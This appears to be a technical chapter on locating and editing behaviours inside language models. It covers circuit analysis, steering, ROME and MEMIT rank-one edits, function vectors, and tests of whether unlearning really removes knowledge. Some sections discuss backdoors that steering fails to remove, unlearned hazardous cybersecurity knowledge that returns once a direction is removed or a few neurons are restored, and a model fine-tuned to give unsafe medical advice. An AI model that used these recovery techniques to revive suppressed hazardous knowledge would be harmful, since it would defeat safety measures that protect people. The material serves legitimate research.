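Circuits of edges recovered the anchoring effect much better than circuits of whole components. With EAP-IG, edge circuits scored 0.92 to 0.97 on the area under the faithfulness curve, and component circuits scored 0.60 to 0.71, with scores capped at 1. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring belongs to pathways between components, not to isolated "biased" components. However, part of the advantage must come from finer resolution, since a circuit of edges can include one of a head's connections and leave out the rest.

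Low and high anchors act through much the same pathways. Among the top 5% of edges, 66% to 71% were the same for both, and circuits found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that these pathways carry whatever number the prompt contains, since a mechanism that pushed every estimate downwards would not work for high anchors.

The design leaves a simpler explanation open because the anchor's value is always one of the nine options. Heads that match repeated numbers could favour that option without affecting the model's estimate of the quantity. Attention heads often do this kind of matching, and most of the edges in the top 5% run from one attention head to another. Questions where the anchor is not among the options would help to distinguish matching from anchoring in the ordinary sense.

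### Behaviour added after pretraining

Instruction tuning is one part of post-training, which also teaches a model to refuse some requests and adopt a style. Comparing the post-trained model with its base model can show whether post-training creates new mechanisms or changes how the model uses existing ones.

In the anchoring experiments, base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model shared 64% to 66% of their top 5% of edges, only slightly less than the low- and high-anchor circuits within one model. But the circuits did not transfer as well between versions. For low anchors, base Qwen's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917 at this size, while the circuit ranked on the instruction-tuned version scored 0.291 in the base model. The third of the edges that differ must therefore include some that are necessary for the behaviour in base Qwen.

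*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares neurons in fine-tuned models and their base versions, including models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, post-training mostly changes when existing neurons activate and where their outputs go, and a map of the base model may contain the right neurons without showing how the fine-tuned model uses them.

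Patching activations from one version of a model into the other tests this more directly. In an experiment with landmark US Supreme Court cases, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 27 billion parameters had to decide each case and name the legal principles behind the decision. Probes could usually detect these principles in the activations of instruction-tuned models, but not in those of most base models. Copying the relevant layers' activations into the base model produced opinions like the instruction-tuned model's only in Gemma 2 27B. Most of the other patched models wrote incoherent text. Base Qwen2.5-7B named the expected principles in 10 of 12 test cases after patching, compared with 7 for its instruction-tuned version, so the patch did not simply restore the instruction-tuned behaviour.

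Even the success in Gemma is not evidence of a switch. Both versions were given the same case, so the copied activations may have contained the principles for that case rather than a general ability to apply principles. A better test would copy activations from a different case, as Wessel did with donor prompts that used different words. The failures are also hard to interpret, because post-training may have changed how later layers process activations, in which case the base model could not use the copied ones.

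*Decoded but Unused* (2026) studies moral judgement by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 dilemmas, separating what a model represents from what it uses. It considers the possibility that the earlier layers detect how a dilemma is framed and the middle layers carry this information into the model's judgement. Post-training could alter either stage, but a probe on the early layers would detect only a change to the first.

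### What recurs across models

Factual recall happens in a fairly stable order within the GPT family. In models from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), Meng and colleagues found strong MLP effects at the subject's last token, while attention dominated at the prompt's final token. The layers with the largest effects differed between models, so a layer number from one model doesn't reliably carry over to another. Qwen differs more, because its important early layers are attention layers rather than MLPs.

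The relationships between abilities also recur across models. Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by their shared neurons in six models and found similar rankings, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.70. The effects of switching off neurons were somewhat less consistent, at 0.59. These figures compare patterns of sharing rather than individual neurons, because a neuron in one model has no counterpart in another.

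The highest-scoring edges for anchoring come mostly from middle-to-late layers in Qwen models and from earlier layers in Llama models. Within one model, the distribution over layers is almost identical for low and high anchors, with a correlation above 0.99. Instruction tuning keeps the broad pattern but changes which edges matter most.

A map from one model is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about another, especially about which token positions to examine and which tasks are likely to share neurons, but it doesn't establish which components to edit or monitor in the other model. The low-anchor results in Qwen suggest that even instruction tuning can make a list of such components out of date, so the sweep needs repeating on the version that people will use.

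## Turning a location into an edit

A patch lasts for one run, whereas an edit has to keep working on untested prompts. To make an edit, researchers either intervene on activations every time the model runs or change the weights once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, note that switching off a component is the same operation in a sweep and in an edit, though the purpose differs.

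| Type of edit | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off or scaling | Multiplies a component's output by zero or another number | Whenever the component writes something |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector to an activation | At every chosen token, whatever the prompt |
| Rank-one weight edit | Makes a weight matrix add one fixed direction to its output | In proportion to how well the input matches a chosen pattern |
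| Fine-tuning located weights | Changes some weights by gradient descent and freezes the rest | Depends on the training data |

### Scaling and steering activations

For an activation *h* and a strength *β*, the two simplest edits are

scaling: *h* → (1 + *βα*) × *h*

steering: *h* → *h* + *βv*

where *α* is a number and *v* a vector. Scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already writes, but steering can add anything.

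*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares scaling with steering by learning a separate *α* or *v* for each layer and token position. One task gives the model a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris", and then asks for the capital. A positive *β* should make the model prefer "Berlin", and a negative *β* "Paris". For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling needs 912 learned numbers and steering needs 1,459,200.

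In GPT-2 small, steering scored −0.06 on the training prompts and −0.12 on new ones, where 0 means the edit always produces the intended preference. Scaling scored −0.99 and −1.57. Both did badly on prompts with a different wording, where steering scored −2.16 and scaling −2.66. This must be partly because the edits are applied at fixed positions, and a new wording moves the tokens. But a version that doesn't depend on position, because it calculates each *α* from the activation itself, still scored −2.10.

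When the researchers learned the steering vectors five times, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. The fits agreed closely on which places needed the largest change in the activation's length (rank correlation 0.979), but much less on where the direction changed most (correlation 0.350). Many directions can therefore have the same effect, so finding one that works is weak evidence that the model itself uses it.

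In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used a single learned vector at four different strengths to steer a model towards four different tasks. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steered well for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third. Doubling a steering vector may therefore produce a different effect rather than a stronger one, so experimenters have to test every strength and combination they plan to use.

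Steering can also fail to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a trigger. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. Steering also damaged the models' written answers, and multiple-choice benchmarks did not detect all of the damage.

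### Writing facts into an MLP layer

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key *k*, and the layer's output is the value *Wk*. ROME takes three steps to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on several texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neurons' activations at the subject's last token. Call the average *k*\*.
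2. **Find the value.** Use gradient descent to find an output vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the model's general description of the Space Needle.
3. **Change the matrix.** Choose the new matrix so that it turns *k*\* into exactly *v*\* and otherwise disturbs the layer's outputs as little as possible.

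The third step has an exact solution:

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, and shows which combinations of neurons are usually active. The change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row.

The formula also gives the effect on every other input. An input with key *k* receives this share of the change:

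share = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Suppose keys have only two numbers and *k*\* is (1, 1). In ordinary text, the first number's average square is 4, the second's is 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0.25, 1), so the output for the key (1, 0) changes by 20% as much as the output for *k*\*, and the output for (0, 1) changes by 80% as much. Without *C*, both figures would be 50%. ROME makes the edit depend mostly on the neuron that is less active in ordinary text, which reduces the disturbance elsewhere but does not prevent it.

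Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended the method to thousands of facts at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT. If the columns of *K* are the new keys and the columns of *R* are the changes in output that they require, the change to the matrix is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*λC* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

where a larger *λ* gives more protection to existing outputs. The new facts no longer have to fit exactly, because the formula balances them against each other and against everything else the layer does. With one fact and *λ* close to zero, it reduces to the ROME formula. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the required change, the next makes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last layer makes up the rest.

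To fine-tune located weights, the experimenter computes the gradient of a training loss and either updates only those weights or gives them a higher learning rate than the others. This requires no theory of keys and values. The chosen weights can range from those of one neuron to those of a whole layer. Fine-tuning has no equivalent of *C* to protect the model's behaviour on other inputs, so researchers often limit how much each weight can change.

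Tests of a factual edit usually check whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, and whether it keeps its old answers about similar subjects. After an edit that places Paris in another country, for example, the model should also complete "Paris is situated in" with the new country, but should still place Marseille in France.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

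If ROME works because it changes the place where the model keeps a fact, it should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this for each of their 652 facts in GPT-J. They applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured the result with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / (1 − *p*(before))

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. If the edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. The tracing effect, measured for the same fact and layer, is the fraction of the probability lost to noise that returns when a window of five MLP layers is restored.

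They then fitted regressions to see which of the two variables predicts the rewrite score.

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

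By itself, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Almost every edit succeeded, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% attributed to layer probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others.

This makes the follow-up experiments more important. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing measures. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

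| Problem | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise corrupts the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise corrupts the subject |

They tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average across these conditions, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

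The link was strongest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with up to 1.5 elsewhere. This difference is statistically reliable but small. Fact Forcing is the only problem that uses a noisy subject, and Hase and colleagues conclude that this explains the stronger link. That makes sense because in both tracing and Fact Forcing, the intervention has to restore information that the noise removed, while in ordinary editing the information is intact and the edit has to override it. Even for Fact Forcing, an experimenter would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer.

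The result held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, and a sweep that set activations to zero. It also held for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in few enough layers for a five-layer edit to cover. But all the tests used short factual prompts, MLP layers and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about refusal, sycophancy or maps of attention heads.

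Tracing was still useful for choosing where in the prompt to intervene. It highlighted the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing was less informative about which type of component to edit, since attention layers also had large effects. Meng and colleagues chose MLP layers only after comparing edits.

### Why edits work in other places

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information added by other layers. An edit at layer 5 could change the subject's representation so that later layers retrieve a different city. An edit at layer 20 could write "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh a "Seattle" from earlier layers. They think many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. This surprises them because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that it matters where information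 enters the residual stream.

A rank-one edit may also work through a dormant pathway, as in the patches that Makelov and colleagues studied. The edit writes along a new direction whenever it detects the subject, and later layers may respond to that direction even if the unedited model never used it. A successful edit would then show what later layers can respond to, but not how the model normally recalls the fact. Edit success scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that edits will succeed in many layers.

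Either explanation undermines a common test of a map, which is to edit the located components and take the expected change in behaviour as proof that the location was right. Hase and colleagues point out that this test doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the behaviour could change without editing those components, or whether editing another place would work better. Stoehr and colleagues also say that a successful intervention is necessary, but not sufficient, for believing a localisation.

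*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit shows where a model encodes a behaviour. Earlier research had used probes to locate truthfulness in a small set of attention heads, and had made a model more truthful by steering them. Wang and Veitch adapted a method for aligning whole models so that it finds the best possible edit at any given set of heads. The best edits at randomly chosen heads could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

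This argument is strongest against optimised edits, because optimisation can change the output from almost anywhere in the model. Copying a value from a matched prompt leaves much less freedom to do this. When such a patch succeeds at the located heads and fails at random ones, as in Wessel's experiments on Gemma, that is reasonable evidence for the location.

### Function vectors

The results of a sweep over attention heads can be used directly to build a function vector, which steers the model. Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). They wanted one vector to replace the examples that show a model what task to do, such as naming each country's capital. Their method has four steps.

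1. Run the model on many prompts with ten correct examples each, and average each head's output.
2. Run it on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers and so don't reveal the task. Patch in each head's average output, one head at a time, and measure how far the right answer recovers.
3. Add up the average outputs of the *n* heads with the largest effects.
4. Add the sum to the residual stream at one layer while the model processes a prompt without examples.

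If a few heads carry the task, the model should now perform it as though it had seen the examples.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They also tested task vectors, which, without a sweep, replace the whole residual stream at one layer with its state from a prompt containing examples.

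The table shows the percentage of all model and task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples.

| Accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| More than 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| More than 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
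| More than 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even the default settings include a search for the best layer, and the "best settings" also search over eight values for the number of heads and eight for the strength. Da Silva and colleagues report the highest score from each search, so the figures are likely higher than the method would achieve on a new model without tuning.

The number of heads needed also indicates how localised a behaviour is. Small sets of heads often worked best for recalling facts, word tasks such as antonyms, and translation into English, while translation from English improved with 64 or 128 heads. For naming capitals with Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. It kept improving up to 512 heads, which is half the total and can hardly count as a location.

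Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, but results still depended heavily on the layer. Post-training improved function vectors on average and made task vectors worse. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers and heads, the type of attention, the vocabulary size or other design features explained the differences between models, but found no clear pattern. Success with a function vector in one model is therefore a reason to try the method in another, but isn't enough to predict that it will work.

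### An edit designed by another model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had edited a smaller model without training it. They asked Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

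Like a sweep, the method starts from a contrast between prompts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs it from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one productive piece of reasoning and one that loops. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a loop direction, *u*.

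Astra then edited the second matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. Each column *w* of that matrix is the vector that one neuron writes to the residual stream. The edit is

*w* → *w* − *α*(*u*ᵀ*w*)*u*

With *α* = 1, the neuron no longer writes along the loop direction. With *α* = 6, a neuron that used to write +1 along *u* writes −5, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active. Astra tried several versions on batches of training problems.

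| Strength, *α* | Neurons edited in each layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | about 9% |
| 1 | All | 33% |
| 2 | All | 43% |
| 3 | All | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

As a control, Astra also edited along a random direction instead of *u*, and this reached only 12.5%. The final version edits the 64 columns in each layer that write most strongly along *u* during loops. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers 131,072 weights in total. The share of MATH-500 runs that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, because looping had caused failures there too.

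TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, shows how the edit acts on recorded runs. The push against the loop direction is about two to four times as large inside loops as elsewhere in the same run. In the original model, only 0.4% of the tokens inside loops had a probability below 90%. In the edited model, 15.9% of the same tokens did, so the edited model had more chances to leave the loop. These measurements cover only four loops.

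Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement blurs two abilities. Astra read the weights of some networks without tools and identified what the networks do, but they had only 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For the Qwen edit, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. In another experiment, Astra could not tell from the weights which version of Gemma 3 was sycophantic, even with Python. It succeeded in all three trials once it could see attention patterns on texts of its choice, so activations made the difference, as they did in finding the loop direction.

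ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, a reply from a group at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the edit amounts to activation steering. All the edited columns change by multiples of *u*, so the change to the matrix is *uv*ᵀ, where *v* has one number per neuron. For neuron activations *h*, the edited layer therefore adds

(*v*ᵀ*h*) × *u*

to the residual stream. This is steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. The group also trained a "sensing vector" to set this strength, which improved the results further.

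The algebra is correct, and it also applies to ROME, which adds a fixed vector in proportion to how well the neurons' activations match a pattern. Any rank-one edit to an MLP's output matrix is steering of this kind. Putting it in the weights has the practical advantage that the edited model runs on ordinary software. The reply therefore does not undermine Astra's results, but it does make the method much less new. Astra followed a procedure that researchers already used, and chose its settings well.

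Astra spent about eight hours searching for the columns and the strength, but Barry shows that much of this search was unnecessary. Barry instead solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the smallest *v* that pushes looping tokens away from *u* and leaves productive tokens almost unchanged. This took a few minutes and edited 8 columns per layer instead of 64. MATH-500 accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

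Barry also tried a loop direction derived from the model's own outputs, with repetitions labelled by a simple detector. This reached 47.8%. The San Diego group found that Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than real outputs. In Barry's test the advantage was only about 4 points, so the choice of texts may matter less when an optimiser sets the strengths.

The random-direction control is good evidence that the direction matters, but not that looping arises in layers 15 and 19, because both the control and Barry's edits used those layers. Astra's 64 columns per layer are not the only ones that work, since a much smaller set did as well. The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing the weights could remove an obstacle to an ability but could not add a missing ability.

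### Choosing an edit from a map

Noising scores are the better guide for edits meant to stop a behaviour, and denoising scores for edits meant to produce one. For example, an engineer who wanted to stop GPT-2 small from choosing the right name would do better to start with S-Inhibition head 8.6 than with the Name Movers, because removing the Name Movers barely reduces the model's performance.

A map can also narrow down which token positions to try, but the experimenter should choose the layer by testing edits. In a 32-layer model, this means applying the same edit at each layer to a sample of facts or prompts, then choosing the layer with the best average result on held-out examples. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a different layer for each fact from its trace would barely improve the results.

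Maps of other behaviours help to predict an edit's side effects. If a component also scores highly for arithmetic or grammar, switching it off will probably damage that ability, so an edit that acts only on particular inputs is safer. With ROME, the experimenter can partly predict side effects before altering any weights, by using its formula to calculate what share of the change any other prompt will receive.

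Tests should compare the finished edit with equally tuned edits of the same kind at random components, matched in type and number. If the random edits work as well, the finished edit may still be useful, but its success didn't depend on the map. The tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, and apply the edit at the exact strength that people will use.

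## Judging whether an unwanted behaviour has been removed

An edit can stop a behaviour by removing what produces it or by blocking one route to the output. The two look the same on the prompts used to design the edit, so the engineer should check three things before calling the behaviour removed.

1. The behaviour does not appear on new prompts or in other formats, such as paraphrases, multiple-choice questions and prompts that someone has written to bring it out.
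2. The behaviour does not return in a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly on part of the removed material and checks whether the rest comes back.
3. The model keeps its other abilities, including its knowledge of similar subjects and the quality of its written answers.

Models can fail the first check after doing well on standard benchmarks. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts brought much of it back. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3% of tests.

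Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced a widely copied relearning test in 2024. The experimenter splits the removed facts into two halves, retrains the model on one half, and tests it on the other. The retraining contains no information about the facts in the test, so if they come back, the model must have kept them in some form. One way to score the result is

recovered share = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after the edit) / (accuracy before the edit − accuracy after the edit)

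If a model's accuracy on the facts was 90% before the edit, 30% after it and 75% after relearning, the recovered share is 45/60, or 0.75.

The test works only if the two halves are independent. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) gives an example where they are not. One edit there made models answer that every basketball player plays golf. Retraining on half of the players teaches the model to answer "basketball" for people in this group, so it can answer correctly for the other half without having retained any facts about them. Retraining can also improve the model's guesses. The ideal comparison is a model that never saw the facts and received the same retraining, but training one from scratch is usually too expensive.

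The relearning test matters most when other people can retrain the model, as they can with open weights. For a company that keeps its weights private, suppressing the behaviour may be enough if the suppression withstands determined prompting.

### Editing where a model looks up a fact

Guo and colleagues used these checks to test whether the choice of components affects how long an edit lasts. In their account, factual recall has a lookup stage and an extraction stage. Certain MLP layers look up stored information about a subject and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the attribute relevant to the prompt and turn it into an answer.

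They expected causal tracing and attribution patching to favour the extraction components, because these methods score a component by its effect on the output. Extraction components affect the output directly, while the lookup is spread over more of the model. Editing the extraction components would leave the fact in the residual stream, where a different kind of prompt could still elicit it.

To locate the lookup of athletes' sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This would not work for CounterFact, a dataset of general facts, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. They instead used path patching, first to find the components that directly affect the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and then to find the MLP layers that act through those components. The lookup edits for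 CounterFact also relied on patching, but the patches measured each layer's effect on an intermediate step.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The cut-offs left the same number of parameters to train under each selection method. In the main experiment, they trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of 1,567 athletes, and added loss terms to protect the other facts and ordinary text prediction.

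Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. Models with these edits chose the new answer over 40% more often than models with any other edit. In the relearning test, retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by output effects, the probes still identified the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. They identified it least often after lookup edits.

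The dataset has only three sports, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed among them would be right about a third of the time. If the relearning figures are accuracies, the 20% is not evidence that any knowledge survived, and part of the 63% could come from guessing.

The relearning evidence comes only from this task. Retraining recovered nothing on CounterFact, whichever components the edit had changed. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, most choices of components worked about equally well. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest localisation can help if it finds the stage that supplies the fact.

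*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a more recent method, PISCES, which separates a model's parameters into parts, edits the parts that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and reassembles the parameters. Because PISCES selects what to edit by what it encodes rather than by its effect on one answer, it should be less likely to change only the extraction stage.

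### Hidden hazardous knowledge

Shone and Dunlap studied 23 models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. The figures here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. To choose a letter, a model also has to match the answer it ranks first to a label, and unlearning can break that step without changing the ranking.

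The methods hide knowledge in two main ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR block the answer near the output. The right answer becomes the top prediction partway through the layers, then drops below other candidates. Training does this crudely, by amplifying a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text. These neurons become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active for TAR.

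Other methods turn cybersecurity text into something like a backdoor trigger. Whenever the model reads such text, a disturbance spreads through its later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test seem to work this way.

Two experiments recovered answers that unlearning had suppressed. Unlearning with K-FADE or CUT shifts a model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning returned some suppressed answers to first place. Restoring these neurons resembles a denoising patch, with the original model as the clean run.

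A few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the restored knowledge. In their companion work on ordinary facts, Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase a single fact. The restored neurons more probably control access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

The number of models that hide answers may also be higher than 14 out of 23. At the start, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions. If these were the same questions as in the main comparison, those models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of the answers, even though most of the answers were still there.

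Relearning tests support the same conclusion. 凤凰网 reports that in Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments, retraining on some of the removed facts restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its level before unlearning.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model by patching between models

When fine-tuning has made a model misbehave, the engineer often still has the original model and can patch between the two. To do this, the engineer runs both models on the same prompt and copies chosen activations from the original into the fine-tuned one.

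In one exploratory experiment, a researcher tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of 2,368 MLP neurons each. The search took four steps.

1. Rank the units by how much the fine-tuning changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these alone, and measure how far the model moves towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions.
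3. Keep the units with unusually large effects, and check them on ordinary science questions.
4. Add the best units one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. The researcher then compared several repairs on 36 new medical questions. Another language model graded the written answers without information about which repair had produced them.

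| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Patch of 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removal of one direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Edit of one dictionary feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The patch came close to the original model. The next best repair was putting three safe examples in the prompt, even though this needs no access to the model's internals. With 36 questions, the patch's lead over the examples in safe answers (27 against 23) could easily be chance, but the difference in unsafe answers (1 against 9) probably isn't.

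On the multiple-choice questions, the 17 chosen heads raised the margin for the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But they also raised the margin for the right answer on science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Part of the medical improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards right answers.

The fine-tuning acted on the MLP layers, yet the search selected only attention heads. Units whose weights had changed more did not have larger effects on the answers (rank correlation −0.167), so a list of changed weights would have been a poor guide to the repair. For the same reason, the first step of the search may have discarded useful units.

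The researcher repeated the search on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same kind of training. At first the patch hardly helped, because the limit on changes to the science score suited Qwen but excluded almost every unit in Llama. With a looser limit, the patch raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while the original Llama model gave 24.

Patching corrects the bad advice only while the patch is applied. It leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, so the behaviour has not been removed. It also requires both the original and fine-tuned models in memory, and an engineer who has the original could use that instead, unless the fine-tuning also taught something worth keeping. All 36 questions were medical, so they don't test whether patching corrects misbehaviour on other subjects, which can also result from this kind of training.

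A further test illustrates the danger of relying on multiple-choice scores. To see whether the average difference between the two models' activations would cause the bad advice, the researcher added it to the original model. The margin for safe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. That score alone would suggest that the direction had installed the behaviour, but 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 for the random direction, and only 2 were unsafe, compared with 1.

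*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also restores safe behaviour by patching the activations of "safety neurons", which make up about 5% of the neurons in the models it studies. That would be about 23,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so this kind of repair is not necessarily small.

### Comparing good and bad answers to one prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe an OpenAI method for finding candidate features without a second model or a second prompt. They give a misaligned model the same prompt many times and pair acceptable replies with unacceptable ones. They then use attribution to estimate which dictionary features in the prompt made the unacceptable reply more likely.

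For a feature with direction *d*, the estimate at each token of the prompt is

*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the activation at that token and *ā* is the average activation over many prompts. *L* is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability, and *g* is the gradient of *L* with respect to *a*. A positive *δ* means returning the feature to its average level would make the reply less likely.

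Suppose a feature is 3 above its average, and the slope of the loss along its direction is −0.4 for the bad reply and 0.1 for the good one. Setting the feature to its average would then change the loss by an estimated 1.2 for the bad reply and −0.3 for the good one, a difference of 1.5. Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and the whole difference comes from the slopes. A feature already at its average has an estimate of zero for both replies, even if steering with it would have a strong effect.

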